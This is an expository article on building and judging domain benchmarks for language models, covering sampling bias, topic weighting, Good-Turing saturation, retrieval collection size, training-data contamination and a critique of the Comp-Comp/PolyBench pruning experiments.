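A correlation this small is easy to overlook. In a tied race, it would occur if 0.95% of Trump's voters responded and 1.05% of everyone else did. The sample would then put Trump at 47.5% instead of 50%. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million responses is less than 0.1 percentage points, while a random sample of 400 has a margin of about 5 points. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the way a larger dataset can make people more confident in a wrong estimate.

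The problem recurred in 2024. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found that errors in Trump's estimated share exceeded 10 standard errors in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas. In small states with smaller samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, the errors stayed within the usual interval.

Size does help when a sample covers most of its population, because (1 − f)/f then approaches zero. In one of Meng's comparisons, records covering 80% of a population give a more accurate estimate than a 1% survey with a 60% response rate, unless the records' ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's.

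### What carries over to questions

Meng's formula assumes a population that someone could list, such as eligible voters. Nobody has a list of every question a lawyer or a tenant might ask, so f is unknown and the correlation ρ has no definite value. If a test of 10,000 questions overstates a model's accuracy by 10 points, as in the coverage example, ρ is 0.023 when a million questions are possible and 0.0023 when 100 million are.

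The equivalent random sample can still be used despite this difficulty, because an evaluator can calculate it directly from the bias. With a true accuracy of 75%, σ² is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875, and dividing this by the squared bias, 0.01, gives about 19. A test that misses 40% of the domain in this way therefore estimates accuracy over the whole domain no better than 19 random questions would. Including random error, 200 questions from such a test are equivalent to about 18 random questions, and 20,000 are equivalent to about 19.

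This figure differs from the effective number of questions for shared sources, which compares only standard errors. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) draws the same distinction for surveys, where the traditional effective sample size also leaves out selection bias.

The calculation requires knowing the bias, and Meng stresses that ρ cannot be determined from the sample, which contains only people who responded. Similarly, a benchmark's results cannot show how a model would do on topics the benchmark omits. The housing association would need outside evidence, such as 100 messages drawn at random from its log of tenants' questions. If the chatbot answered 75 of them correctly, the usual interval would run from 67% to 83%, and staff would have good reason to doubt a benchmark score of 85%. Because the log is a real list, Meng's formula applies to it exactly, but only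 for questions that tenants have already asked.

Selection is only one source of error. Meng's framework assumes that the recorded values are correct, which in a benchmark would require a correct answer key and scorer. *Big data, big problems* (2021) criticizes the framework for leaving out other survey errors and argues that it does not show whether a survey can track trends. The point about trends also applies to benchmarks, because a test that overstates every version of a chatbot by about 10 points can still show whether the latest one has improved, as long as the change affects covered and missing topics alike.

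### Which topics should count most

Coverage recall and the true score over a domain both depend on the topic weights. In this invented example, repairs make up 60% of tenants' questions, fees 30% and gas leaks 10%. Model C scores 90% on repairs, 85% on fees and 60% on gas leaks, while Model D scores 82%, 80% and 90%. The last row assumes that a wrong answer about a gas leak does 20 times as much harm as one about repairs or fees.

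| Weights | Repairs | Fees | Gas leaks | Model C | Model D | Coverage recall if the test omits gas leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 78.3% | 84.0% | 0.67 |
| Frequency | 60% | 30% | 10% | 85.5% | 82.2% | 0.90 |
| Frequency × cost of error | 21% | 10% | 69% | 68.8% | 87.3% | 0.31 |

Model C gives the better answer more often, but Model D is much safer. A test without gas leaks would look nearly complete if questions were weighted only by frequency, but it would miss most of the total weight if the weights also included the harm a wrong answer can do.

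Even equal weights depend on how someone drew up the list of topics. If staff split repairs into boilers, damp, windows, locks and drains, repairs would count five times as much as fees. Guo, Kai and colleagues (2025) warn in *SDBench* that unevenly distributed data can misstate a model's ability, and they aim for a uniform distribution. That prevents accidental clusters, but if a few topics dominate daily work, a uniform test will not predict how often users get a right answer.

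Weighting topics by frequency suits a buyer who wants to know how many users a model will serve well, but it requires usage data and gives almost no weight to rare emergencies. Also weighting them by the harm an error would do corrects the second problem but relies on judgment. If the gas-leak multiplier were 2 instead of 20, Models C and D would score 83.2% and 82.9%, practically a tie. For a test with many different users, the best solution is probably to publish a score for each topic so that readers can apply their own weights.

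Medical examiners have long used both the frequency and the seriousness of conditions to decide how many questions each topic gets. *The pearls and pitfalls of setting high-quality multiple choice questions* (Naidoo, 2023) describes this for the surgery section of an exam for family doctors. Examiners rate how often each condition occurs from 1 to 3 and how serious it is from 1 to 4, then multiply the two. Gastrointestinal bleeding gets 3 × 4 = 12, and hemorrhoids get 3 × 1 = 3. They then divide each score by the total for all topics, 163, and multiply by the 20 available questions, which gives about 1.5 questions for bleeding and 0.4 for hemorrhoids.

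So few questions cover only 15 of the 32 topics in Naidoo's example, which is a coverage recall of 0.47 if all topics count equally, but 0.66 by Naidoo's own weights. The coarse scale has odd effects. A condition seen daily gets only three times the frequency rating of one seen less than once every three months. Aneurysms, rated rare but immediately life-threatening, score 4 and get no question, while abscesses score 6 and get one.

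A broad topic may need more questions than a narrow one of equal importance, because its questions differ more from one another. Hamamoto, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability across content areas in progress tests assessing medical knowledge*, studied a 120-question test for medical students in Brazil that gave each of six areas 20 questions until 2022. They judged 20 too few for internal medicine, which ranges from heart attacks to arthritis. In 2023 the schools dropped basic sciences as a separate area and gave internal medicine 34 questions. The internal consistency of the internal medicine questions, a measure of how well students' results on them agree, then rose to the highest of the five remaining areas.

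This is weak evidence for unequal numbers of questions. Internal consistency tends to rise when a test gets longer, and the 2023 test also included questions that had performed well in earlier years. The average differences between areas from 2017 to 2023 were not statistically significant (p = 0.054). The breadth of internal medicine is a more convincing argument than the measurements.

### Blueprints and construct validity

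Naidoo's table is part of a test blueprint, a plan that sets the topics, skills and number of questions for each before anyone writes the questions. Many blueprints are grids. The blueprint of the progress test for medical students in the Netherlands crosses disciplines such as surgery with categories such as the respiratory system. Naidoo suggests that an exam might also devote 10% of its questions to understanding, 80% to applying knowledge and 10% to analysis. These levels come from Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental tasks from recall to more complex work.

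Some builders of language-model benchmarks use similar plans. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) describes a way to generate questions, organized by practice and Bloom level, from a field's practice guidelines. A blueprint only helps if people follow it. *Analysis of Physiology Theory Question Papers for Competency-Based Medical Education Implementation*, a study of university exams in Gujarat, reports several neglected topics and cites earlier reviews in which examiners had a blueprint but did not use it consistently.

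Educational researchers use blueprints to reduce two threats to what they often call construct validity. The construct is the ability that a test should measure, such as clinical reasoning, and nobody can measure it directly. Construct under-representation means that the test leaves out part of the construct, so low coverage recall is one form of it. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct, such as confusing wording, affects the scores.

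Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Random sampling was used for at least some questions in 17.1% of the benchmarks, while 12.3% relied entirely on convenience samples, meaning whatever data were easily available. Another 27.0% used convenience samples in part, although the paper later gives 27.0% as the total share of benchmarks that used them. Just over half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Reviewers had to use judgment in assigning categories, and they agreed moderately on 46 papers that two people reviewed, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

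Bean and colleagues use AIME as an example of how a convenient source can distort a test. AIME is a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark that reuses AIME questions cannot measure how well a model handles large numbers, and adding past years' exams would not change that. Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling or sampling within defined groups. They argue that a small, well-designed set can be more valid than a larger one, which is consistent with the coverage arithmetic.

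Even a question set with perfect coverage recall and item precision can test the wrong ability. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required a particular output format, such as JSON, a notation for structured data, so a model may fail a question by giving the correct answer in the wrong format. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Diddee and colleagues found that changing the kind of task can also change how models rank. On questions about Hinduism, some of the best models on a multiple-choice test ranked near the bottom when they had to complete passages of text. Similarly, the housing association could write a sound multiple-choice question on every topic and still not learn whether its chatbot asks tenants which lease they signed before giving a notice period.

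## How much text a domain evaluation needs

People who build evaluations often respond to gaps in a question set by gathering more documents. Whether that helps depends on how the documents will be used. An evaluation can use them as source text for writing questions, as the collection a model searches while it answers, or as training material.

The effect of adding text depends on how the text is used. More source text can reveal topics that the questions miss, but it doesn't change the existing questions. Enlarging the collection being searched can make the same question easier or harder. More training text changes the model, and if that text overlaps with the test, the score no longer measures how well the model answers questions it hasn't seen.

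One corpus can serve several of these purposes. The housing association's staff write questions from its 43 documents, the chatbot searches the same documents, and a vendor might train a model on them. *Automated Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Task-Specific Exam Generation* (2024) builds exams from four collections, ranging from 188 financial filings to 13,000 abstracts of scientific papers, to test models that search the same collections. A builder who reports the size of a corpus should also report what the corpus was used for.

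### When more source text stops adding topics

A saturation curve plots the number of different topics found against the number of documents read. It rises steeply at first and flattens as most new documents cover topics already found. Suppose the association also has an archive of several thousand letters to tenants. Staff read letters in random order and note the main topic of each.

| Letters read | Topics found | Topics found only once | Estimated unseen share |
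|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14 | 9 | 36% |
| 50 | 20 | 9 | 18% |
| 100 | 25 | 6 | 6% |
| 200 | 28 | 4 | 2% |

The last column is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It estimates the share of the archive that is about topics the staff haven't met yet:

unseen share ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of letters read and f₁ is the number of topics that appeared in exactly one of them. To see why this works, suppose staff set aside each of the 100 letters in turn and check whether the other 99 include its topic. They do for 94 letters, but not for the six that are the only ones on their topics. A letter picked at random from the 100 therefore has a 6% chance of covering a topic missing from the rest, and the next letter from the archive has about the same chance of covering a new topic.

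After 200 letters, another 100 would add an estimated two topics at most. Staff could reasonably stop there, though the 2% figure is based on only four topics, and the true share could easily be half or twice that. The missing topics may also be important despite being rare, since they could include gas leaks.

The estimate depends on how finely staff divide the topics. If they split repairs into boilers, damp and locks, more topics will appear only once and the curve will flatten later. A program can count technical terms instead, but the number of different terms may never level off because rare names and misspellings keep appearing as more text is added. The unseen share is then more useful because it gives very rare terms little weight.

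Good-Turing also assumes random draws, and it applies only to the archive they come from. Staff could read ten years of meeting minutes until the unseen share was close to zero and still find nothing about broken boilers. Further documents are still useful after the curve flattens, because questions from new documents on old topics raise the effective number of questions.

### Benchmarks built from large corpora

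Several recent systems turn very large corpora into tests automatically. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) starts from 1.56 million scientific papers containing 28 billion tokens. For each field, a program extracts about 300 keywords from the abstracts and finds related sentences in the papers. It then cuts each sentence off just before a technical term, which the model must predict. One sentence about reinforcement learning stops after "Experience", where the missing word is "Replay". The model scores better the higher it ranks the correct word among all possible next tokens.

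The program's target is 50 prompts per keyword, or about 15,000 per field. But the results were similar with 150 keywords and with 450, so half the list would apparently have worked as well. This suggests saturation in the keywords, although the experiment did not vary the number of papers.

To check the method, Sharma and colleagues wrote 281 similar prompts by hand from a deep learning textbook. Across six models, the average ranks on the two tests had a correlation of 0.99. The agreement is strong even with so few models, since a standard 95% interval runs from 0.91 to almost 1. But both tests use sentence completion, so the result may not hold for an expert test in another format.

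The evidence is weaker outside artificial intelligence because only that field had a handwritten test. For physics, biology and economics, the comparison was with prompts written by the language model Claude. In artificial intelligence, results on Claude's prompts had a correlation of 0.91 with results on the handwritten ones, but with six models the interval runs from 0.38 to 0.99.

*SciCustom* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) selects from 2.0 million existing question-answer pairs instead of raw text. A small language model labels each pair with topics from a list of 641. When a user asks for a test of, say, organic chemistry, three larger models vote on the ten most relevant topics. A program sorts the pairs by how well they match those topics, and the three models check pairs at different points in the list to find where they stop being relevant. The program picks 100 pairs with about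 the same mix of difficulty and readability as the relevant pool, which can exceed 200,000 pairs. A language model then writes wrong options to turn them into multiple-choice questions.

Rankings of ten models on these 100-question tests matched their rankings on expert tests closely in some fields and only loosely in others. Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.42 in materials science and medical genetics to 0.89 in organic chemistry. The same model ranked first on both tests in eight of the eleven fields.

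Part of the disagreement probably comes from the expert tests, which had between 40 and 429 questions. With 40 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of 7 points. Gu and colleagues also compared the materials science test with a second expert test and found a correlation of only 0.31. Materials science is a broad field, and experts who sample different parts of it can write tests that rank models differently.

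How the program picked questions mattered greatly. When it took the pairs whose text was most similar to the user's request, the correlation with the expert ranking was negative in five of the six branches of chemistry. The full method did better but still picked many off-topic questions. Three master's students reviewed 50 of its chemistry questions and on average judged 92% correct but only 70% relevant to the requested field.

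Other systems work from raw text and also look for new kinds of task. In *AutoTaskEval*, Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a refined version of Bloom's taxonomy to find tasks in legal documents, then generate questions of increasing difficulty. They report that the method covers a wider and more detailed range of tasks than expert benchmarks do and preserves established trends between models. They also tried it on online shopping reviews, which are far less structured than legal texts.

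A large pool of source text is most useful for testing narrow subjects. For example, *SciCustom* could assemble a test on pericyclic reactions, a class of organic reactions that had no separate benchmark. But none of these results shows that a test on an ordinary field needs millions of documents. The strongest correlations came from 100 selected questions in one system and from a keyword list that could be halved in the other.

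### How a larger collection helps a model that searches

In RAG, a program called a retriever picks which passages to give the language model. Many systems use BM25, a formula that scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives more weight to rare words. Dense retrieval instead converts the question and each passage into a vector, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's.

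A larger collection helps when it contains answers that the smaller one lacked. In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) divided 264 million web pages into twelve parts and let five models search one part, then two, and so on up to twelve. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with a reference answer. On 1,769 questions that people had typed into Google, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 40.3 with one part, 46.0 with three and 47.9 with all twelve.

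Most of the gain came from the first three to five parts, after which adding another usually had an effect too small to distinguish from chance. Ning and colleagues attribute the improvement to the retriever, which found a passage containing the answer more often as the collection grew. When given such a passage, the models used it about equally well at every collection size.

These differences are large enough to mislead a buyer. The model with 4 billion parameters scored 44.2 with two parts to search, while a model twice its size scored 42.4 with one. A buyer who compared those published scores without checking the collections would wrongly choose the smaller model.

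*On Retrieval Properties of Samples of Large Collections* (Madigan, Vardi and Weissman, 2003) analyzes why the share of relevant documents among the top search results is usually higher in a full collection than in a sample of it. If a collection grows tenfold with the same mix of documents, it has about ten times as many relevant documents that could fill the first ten places. A question whose answer appears in only one lease clause doesn't benefit in this way.

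### How a larger collection gets in the way

If the collection already contains every answer, new documents can only compete with the right ones. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, give a simple formula for this. Suppose one passage is relevant and each of the other n − 1 passages has an independent chance p of outranking it. The chance that at least one does so is

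P(false positive) = 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)

If p is one in a million, this chance is 1% among 10,000 passages and 63% among a million. For dense retrieval, p also rises when the vectors have fewer dimensions, because there is less room to keep unrelated passages apart. Real vectors cluster together, so actual error rates are much higher than the formula gives for vectors spread evenly in all directions.

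Reimers and Gurevych tested this on 6,980 real search queries. They began with an index of the relevant passages and added random ones until it held 8.8 million. Each query's score is 100 divided by the rank of the relevant passage, so second place scores 50, and anything below tenth place scores 0.

| Passages | BM25 | Dense, 128 numbers, basic training | Dense, 768 numbers, harder training |
|---|---|---|---|
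| 10,000 | 79.9 | 87.5 | 91.5 |
| 100,000 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 79.4 |
| 1 million | 40.1 | 39.8 | 56.1 |
| 8.8 million | 17.6 | 15.7 | 28.6 |

The harder training included irrelevant passages that look relevant. With basic training, the smaller dense retriever scored 7.6 points higher than BM25 on the smallest index and 1.9 points lower on the largest. The other dense retriever stayed 11 to 16 points ahead of BM25.

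Some of the added passages may have answered the query without being labeled relevant, which would exaggerate the fall. So the researchers also filled an index with random strings of letters. With 100 million of these, the better dense retriever ranked a meaningless string above the relevant passage for 7% of queries. BM25 never did, since random strings seldom contain the words in a query.

The same problem affects complete question-answering systems. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on 500 questions about a fictional company as its collection of files grew in 28 steps. The smallest collection contained all 722 documents needed to answer the questions, plus several hundred misleading ones chosen to look relevant. Every later step added only background documents. The table shows scores out of 100 for the correctness and completeness of the answers.

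| Documents | Tokens | BM25 | Agent searching files | Dense retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 1.7 million | 74.7 | 77.4 | 58.1 |
| 6,980 | 8.5 million | 70.1 | 69.9 | 51.0 |
| 42,587 | 50 million | 61.2 | 58.9 | 40.7 |
| 131,876 | 155 million | 55.2 | 50.9 | 36.0 |
| 511,959 | 601 million | 50.5 | 30.7 | 29.9 |

All three set-ups used the same language model. The agent could list folders, search for exact words and open files, with up to 80 model calls per question. Its lead on the smallest collection was within the margin of error, but it finished almost 20 points behind BM25.

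The agent failed mainly because it couldn't find the right files. On a subset of 150 questions with the full collection, it found at least one needed document for 39% of the answerable questions, compared with 72% for BM25. When it did find one, it scored 86, compared with 74 for the BM25 system. Wang and colleagues then replaced its file search with BM25, and its score on the full collection rose from 36.9 to 69.4. A buyer who saw only the original result might have blamed the language model for a weakness in its search tool.

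### The kind of added text matters

BM25 does not always perform so well as a collection grows. In *Robustness of IR Models to Collection Growth*, Lionis, MacAvaney and Ganguly (2026) added 8.8 million older web passages to 171,000 documents about COVID-19. The passages predated the pandemic, so none could answer a question about it. The quality of the top ten results fell by 2% to 24%, depending on the search method. It fell by 22% for BM25 on its own and by 5% for RetroMAE, a dense retriever.

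BM25 is vulnerable here because its word weights depend on the whole collection. In a set of papers about COVID-19, the word "coronavirus" is common and gets little weight. Adding millions of unrelated passages makes it rare, so it can outweigh the words that distinguish one paper from another.

The same dependence can also raise accuracy. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a test of models that do research by searching, expanded its collection from about 100,000 documents to 9.8 million. The accuracy of the model Qwen3-32B fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with dense retrieval but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. BM25 probably improved because the larger collection gave better estimates of which words are rare.

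Text from the same field tends to be more distracting than unrelated text. *FormBench* (2026) tests search in chemical formulation patents, where many passages differ only in small details. As the number of distracting passages grew from about 23,000 to 749,000, all ten retrieval models scored lower, with reported losses of 31% to 82%. The least affected had received extra training on the field. Lionis and colleagues saw smaller losses from a larger expansion, though the two experiments used different retrievers and questions.

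Adding ten years of meeting minutes to the housing association chatbot's collection would be risky, because the minutes mention the same fees and repairs as the current rules, often with figures that no longer apply. Old newspaper articles would probably do less harm.

### What a small test collection can show

Searching a full collection takes a lot of computation, so evaluators often test on part of it. The score can then be too low or too high, depending on how they choose that part. A random tenth of the documents leaves out about 90% of the answers that appear in only one document. If evaluators keep every answer and remove mostly background text, the questions become easier than they would be in real use.

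Extrapolating from small collections is unreliable too. In the company experiment, BM25 lost about 9.5 points for each tenfold increase in documents between the smallest collection and the one with 131,876. Extending that trend to the full collection predicts a score of 49.6, close to the actual 50.5. The agent lost about 12.9 points per tenfold increase over the same range, which predicts 43.3, but it scored 30.7. Between those two sizes, the share of questions on which it used up its 80 calls rose from 15% to 31%, and its accuracy also fell on questions it finished within the limit.

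Shrinking a text collection often changes models' scores more than their rankings. *Jina-ColBERT-v2* (2024), which introduced a multilingual retriever, reports that sampled and full collections agree well when comparing models, but leaves a rigorous analysis to later work. *MMTEB* (2025), a large benchmark for retrieval and related tasks, shrinks collections but keeps hard negatives, which are irrelevant passages that a retriever ranks highly. Removing them would make the test much easier.

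The three search methods in *BrowseComp-Plus* also ranked in the same order after the collection was expanded, which the paper takes as evidence that 100,000 documents are enough. The paper describes the larger collection as roughly ten times the size of the original, but by its own counts it was nearly a hundred times as large, which makes the stable ranking stronger evidence. But the two language models tested on both collections switched places when they used BM25. SearchR1-32B scored 3.9% to Qwen3-32B's 3.5% on the original collection, and 4.7% to Qwen3-32B's 5.4% on the larger one, though gaps this small could be due to chance. Dense retrieval's advantage over BM25 for Qwen3-32B also shrank, from 6.9 points to 1.7.

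A small collection can therefore help an evaluator rule out systems that are far behind, especially when they all search the same way. It can't be used to predict scores at full size, and it can give the wrong ranking when one system uses BM25 and another uses vectors or browses files. A sensible check is to ask the same questions on collections of three or more sizes, each containing the previous one. If the gap between two systems narrows as the collection grows, only a test at full size can show which will be ahead.

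The association can avoid the problem, since its 43 documents are few enough to search in full. Its staff should still record which documents the chatbot could search on the day of the test. Otherwise, if the score drops next year, they may not be able to tell whether the model got worse or the drop came from adding another forty notices.

### When training text overlaps with the test

A model that met a test question during training may remember the answer without being able to work it out. Let c be the share of questions that leaked into the training text, m the model's accuracy on those, and p its accuracy on questions it hasn't seen. If the leaked questions are otherwise typical, its expected score is

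score = (1 − c)p + cm

If a model answers 70% of unseen questions and 95% of leaked questions correctly, and a fifth of the questions have leaked, it scores 75%. A second model that scored 73% without having seen any of the questions would be better but rank lower. Adding questions from the same source doesn't reduce the 5-point inflation if the same share of them has leaked.

Leaks can also stop questions from separating models. When Gu and colleagues took the first 100 relevant questions from their sorted list, the correlation with expert rankings in five health fields fell to between 0.16 and 0.34, compared with 0.42 to 0.78 for the full method. They suspect that the top questions covered textbook facts that appeared in most models' training data, so nearly every model got them right, but they did not test this directly.

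Sharma and colleagues argue that their method removes the problem because a program can produce a new test from fresh text at any time. That works only if the text is newer than the model's training data or has stayed private. Their own experiments used papers from RedPajama, a public dataset for training language models, so some of the models may well have been trained on the sentences they had to complete.

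When a model can search, overlap makes it hard to tell whether it found an answer or remembered it. Ning and colleagues therefore first asked every question without retrieval and then studied the ones the model got wrong. The model could answer 16% to 21% of those with the first part of the web collection, and the second part added only another 3% to 4%.

If the association's chatbot will only ever answer questions about the current lease, a vendor may reasonably train it on the same lease used in the test, as long as the test questions and answer key stay private. But to show that the chatbot can handle other landlords' rules, the vendor needs to test it on documents that were absent from training. Holding back some questions about the same lease would not be enough, because the model would already have learned the clauses that answer them.

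## The Comp-Comp proposal and what its experiments show

A larger corpus or question set may consist mostly of repeats, so Chen and colleagues propose that builders check for them before adding anything. Their method, Comp-Comp, is named after its two principles, comprehensiveness and compactness. The questions should cover every part of the domain, and neither the questions nor the corpus should contain repeats.

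In the first version of their paper, the Comp-Comp researchers argued that "the scaling law" is not always the best principle for building a domain benchmark. In the November 2025 revision, they changed this phrase to "data scaling", which is more accurate because they never fitted a law relating a benchmark's size to its quality. They also renamed the university benchmark in their case study from XUBench to PolyBench.

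### How Comp-Comp adds text and questions

Comp-Comp first converts each text into an embedding, the same kind of vector that dense retrieval uses, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then estimates how densely texts are packed in each region. The paper cites the usual method, kernel density estimation, which places a small, smooth bump at each text's position and adds up the bumps, so a region with many texts gets a high density.

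Doing this separately for the corpus and the questions makes it possible to compare them at any point x:

gap(x) = log(p_C(x) / p_Q(x))

Here p_C is the density of the corpus and p_Q is the density of the questions. The gap is zero in a region that holds equal shares of the corpus and the questions, and positive in one that holds a larger share of the corpus. When the gap exceeds a threshold, t_d, the builder writes new questions for that region.

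Suppose 40% of the housing association's text is about repairs but only 20% of its questions are. The gap is log(0.40/0.20), or 0.69. Fees make up 10% of the text and 30% of the questions, so their gap is −1.10. With t_d set at 0.5, staff would add questions about repairs but not about fees.

The builder adds new text to the corpus only if the correlation between the new text's density and the existing corpus's density is below a second threshold, t_c. Another set of minutes about the same repairs would probably fail this check, while a first policy on charging electric cars would probably pass. The builder then recalculates the densities and looks for gaps again.

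This procedure needs no list of topics and no earlier model results, but it can only find gaps relative to the corpus. If none of the association's documents mention gas leaks, the corpus density there is close to zero and the formula will not flag the missing questions. The procedure also weights each topic by how much text exists about it, not by frequency or harm.

Texts can also be similar but differ in the one detail that matters. A notice that raises the deposit from 400 to 450 reads almost exactly like the notice it replaces, so a filter against repetition could reject the new notice and leave the old figure in the corpus.

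The paper is also unclear about how the questions should be distributed. The gap formula makes them follow the corpus, but Chen and colleagues write in discussing their experiments that the thresholds enforce a uniform distribution across the domain. These goals agree only if the corpus is evenly spread. If a university had 3,000 pages about staff and 50 about fees, a test that followed the corpus would have 60 times as many questions about staff as about fees, while a uniform test would have equal numbers.

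### What is in PolyBench

PolyBench has 24,883 questions about one university. Its sources include staff pages, course records, department pages, FAQs and a forum. Staff pages and course records account for 19,496 of the questions, or 78%.

The questions come in four formats, which the builders tie to levels of thinking adapted from Bloom's taxonomy. Yes-or-no questions test memory. Multiple-choice questions have four options and test understanding of a single passage. Multi-answer questions have eight options, any number of which can be correct, and the harder questions of this type require combining several passages. Answers to open-ended questions range from a few sentences to several paragraphs.

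Programs generated most of the multi-answer questions by querying the database of staff and course records. One template is "Which professors in [department] graduated from [school]?" Questions from the same template are similar, so the effective number of these questions is probably much smaller than the count.

The large share of questions about staff and courses fits poorly with the goal of comprehensiveness. It could be right for this university if its users mostly ask about people and courses, but a density map of the corpus can't show whether they do. Table records are also the easiest material for a program to turn into questions.

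Most of the paper's results are model scores on PolyBench. For example, searching the corpus raised GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 57% to 78%. That is useful to the university, but it isn't evidence for Comp-Comp, because a benchmark built another way might have shown the same thing. Experiments in which the builders shrank the question set or the corpus provide more direct evidence.

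### Cutting the questions

In the first experiment, five models searched the corpus and answered question sets of different sizes. The table gives their scores, which run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely an answer's wording matches that of a reference answer.

| Questions | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2-7B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,591 | 0.084 | 0.092 | 0.374 | 0.295 | 0.360 |
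| 4,070 | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.390 | 0.301 | 0.353 |
| 2,172 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.389 | 0.300 | 0.351 |
| 1,189 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.376 | 0.298 | 0.350 |
| 424 | 0.060 | 0.063 | 0.363 | 0.299 | 0.339 |

Raising t_d from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the number of questions kept from 424 to 4,070, but under the gap rule a higher t_d should lead to fewer new questions. The experiment seems to have used t_d to filter finished questions rather than to decide where to write new ones. If so, it tests only the pruning half of the proposal, not the half that fills gaps.

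The smallest set has 1.7% of the original questions, and Chen and colleagues report that scores on it were 13.5% lower on average. Most of that drop comes from the two Vicuna models, whose scores were below 0.1 on the original set and fell by 29% and 32%. The other three models' scores changed by between −6% and +1%.

All five models kept their order on the 424 questions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models form three widely separated groups: the two Vicunas, then Qwen2-7B, then GLM4-9B and Llama3-8B. Almost any reasonable sample would keep the groups in order, and only the order within the two close pairs is hard to preserve. The Vicunas swapped places on a set of 1,189 questions and tied on one of 2,172, so they probably kept their order on 424 partly by luck.

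Chen and colleagues claim "performance parity" with the full benchmark, but they also argue that the lower scores reveal a bias in it, because ordinary benchmarks contain too many questions that models happen to be good at. These claims are hard to reconcile. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, call the first aim compression and the second repair. Compression means reproducing the original result with fewer questions, so a 13.5% drop counts as an error. Repair means improving on the original result, so a drop could be a correction, but the repaired benchmark then has to be validated as a new test. The lower scores alone don't show which set of questions gives the more accurate result.

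The experiment also has no random subset of the same size for comparison, so it doesn't show whether choosing 424 questions by density worked better than choosing them at random. Even the close match at 4,070 questions doesn't prove that the other 20,000 were redundant, since a random sample of 4,070 would normally give similar scores too.

Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison for a related method in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*. They linked every pair of questions whose embeddings were closer than a threshold, then kept the largest set they could find in which no two questions were linked. They scored 66 models on this set and on 1,000 random subsets of the same size. The score error in the table is the average absolute difference between a model's accuracy on the subset and its accuracy on the full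 benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | Rank correlation with full test, spread-out set | Rank correlation, random sets | Score error, spread-out set (points) | Score error, random sets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 116 of 446 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 200 of 541 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 284 of 1,000 | 0.985 | 0.992 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
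| Omni-MATH (competition mathematics) | 332 of 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

Subsets made by removing near-duplicates ranked the models no better than random subsets did and reproduced their scores less accurately. Kjorvezir and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the changed mix of categories and difficulty, which can shift every model's score in the same direction. A similar change in the mix could explain the lower scores on the 424 PolyBench questions, even if the full set is unbiased.

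The method did have one clear advantage, which may be useful to a builder who wants equal coverage of categories. On the three benchmarks with category labels, its subsets were more evenly balanced across categories than at least 92% of the random ones, even though the method did not use the labels.

They also tested whether one question can replace a similar one by pairing each discarded question with the nearest one they kept. On the three labeled benchmarks, a model got the same result on both questions 58% to 64% of the time. Pairs that shared only a category and difficulty agreed almost exactly as often. So two questions with similar wording are not redundant, and deleting one loses information about the models.

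### The medical check

In the revision, Chen and colleagues also pruned MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. Accuracy was 68.4% on all 1,273 questions and 78.6%, or 22 correct answers, on a subset of 28.

At the original accuracy of 68.4%, a model would get about 19 of 28 questions right, so the improvement amounts to three questions. The standard error for 28 questions is 8.8 points, and the 10.2-point rise is only 1.2 times that. On 28 randomly drawn questions, a model with that original accuracy would get 22 or more right about one time in six.

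On a larger subset of 503 questions, accuracy fell to 66.0%, which is also a small change but in the opposite direction. If pruning had uncovered the model's true ability, both subsets should have moved the score the same way.

Even a large and statistically solid increase in a model's score would not have shown that the smaller test was better, because deleting hard questions can also raise the score. Showing that the test was better would require other evidence, such as closer agreement with doctors' judgments of the same models or more accurate predictions of how often those models err in practice.

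### Cutting the corpus

In the other PolyBench experiment, the models answered questions while searching a smaller or larger corpus. A lower t_c admits less text.

| Corpus entries | Share of full corpus | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2-7B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,376 | 100% | 0.067 | 0.066 | 0.296 | 0.183 | 0.247 |
| 21,821 | 86% | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.317 | 0.160 | 0.172 |
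| 20,821 | 82% | 0.071 | 0.147 | 0.320 | 0.190 | 0.257 |
| 19,498 | 77% | 0.129 | 0.143 | 0.318 | 0.190 | 0.166 |
| 18,714 | 74% | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.317 | 0.189 | 0.257 |
| 16,770 | 66% | 0.069 | 0.119 | 0.302 | 0.187 | 0.250 |
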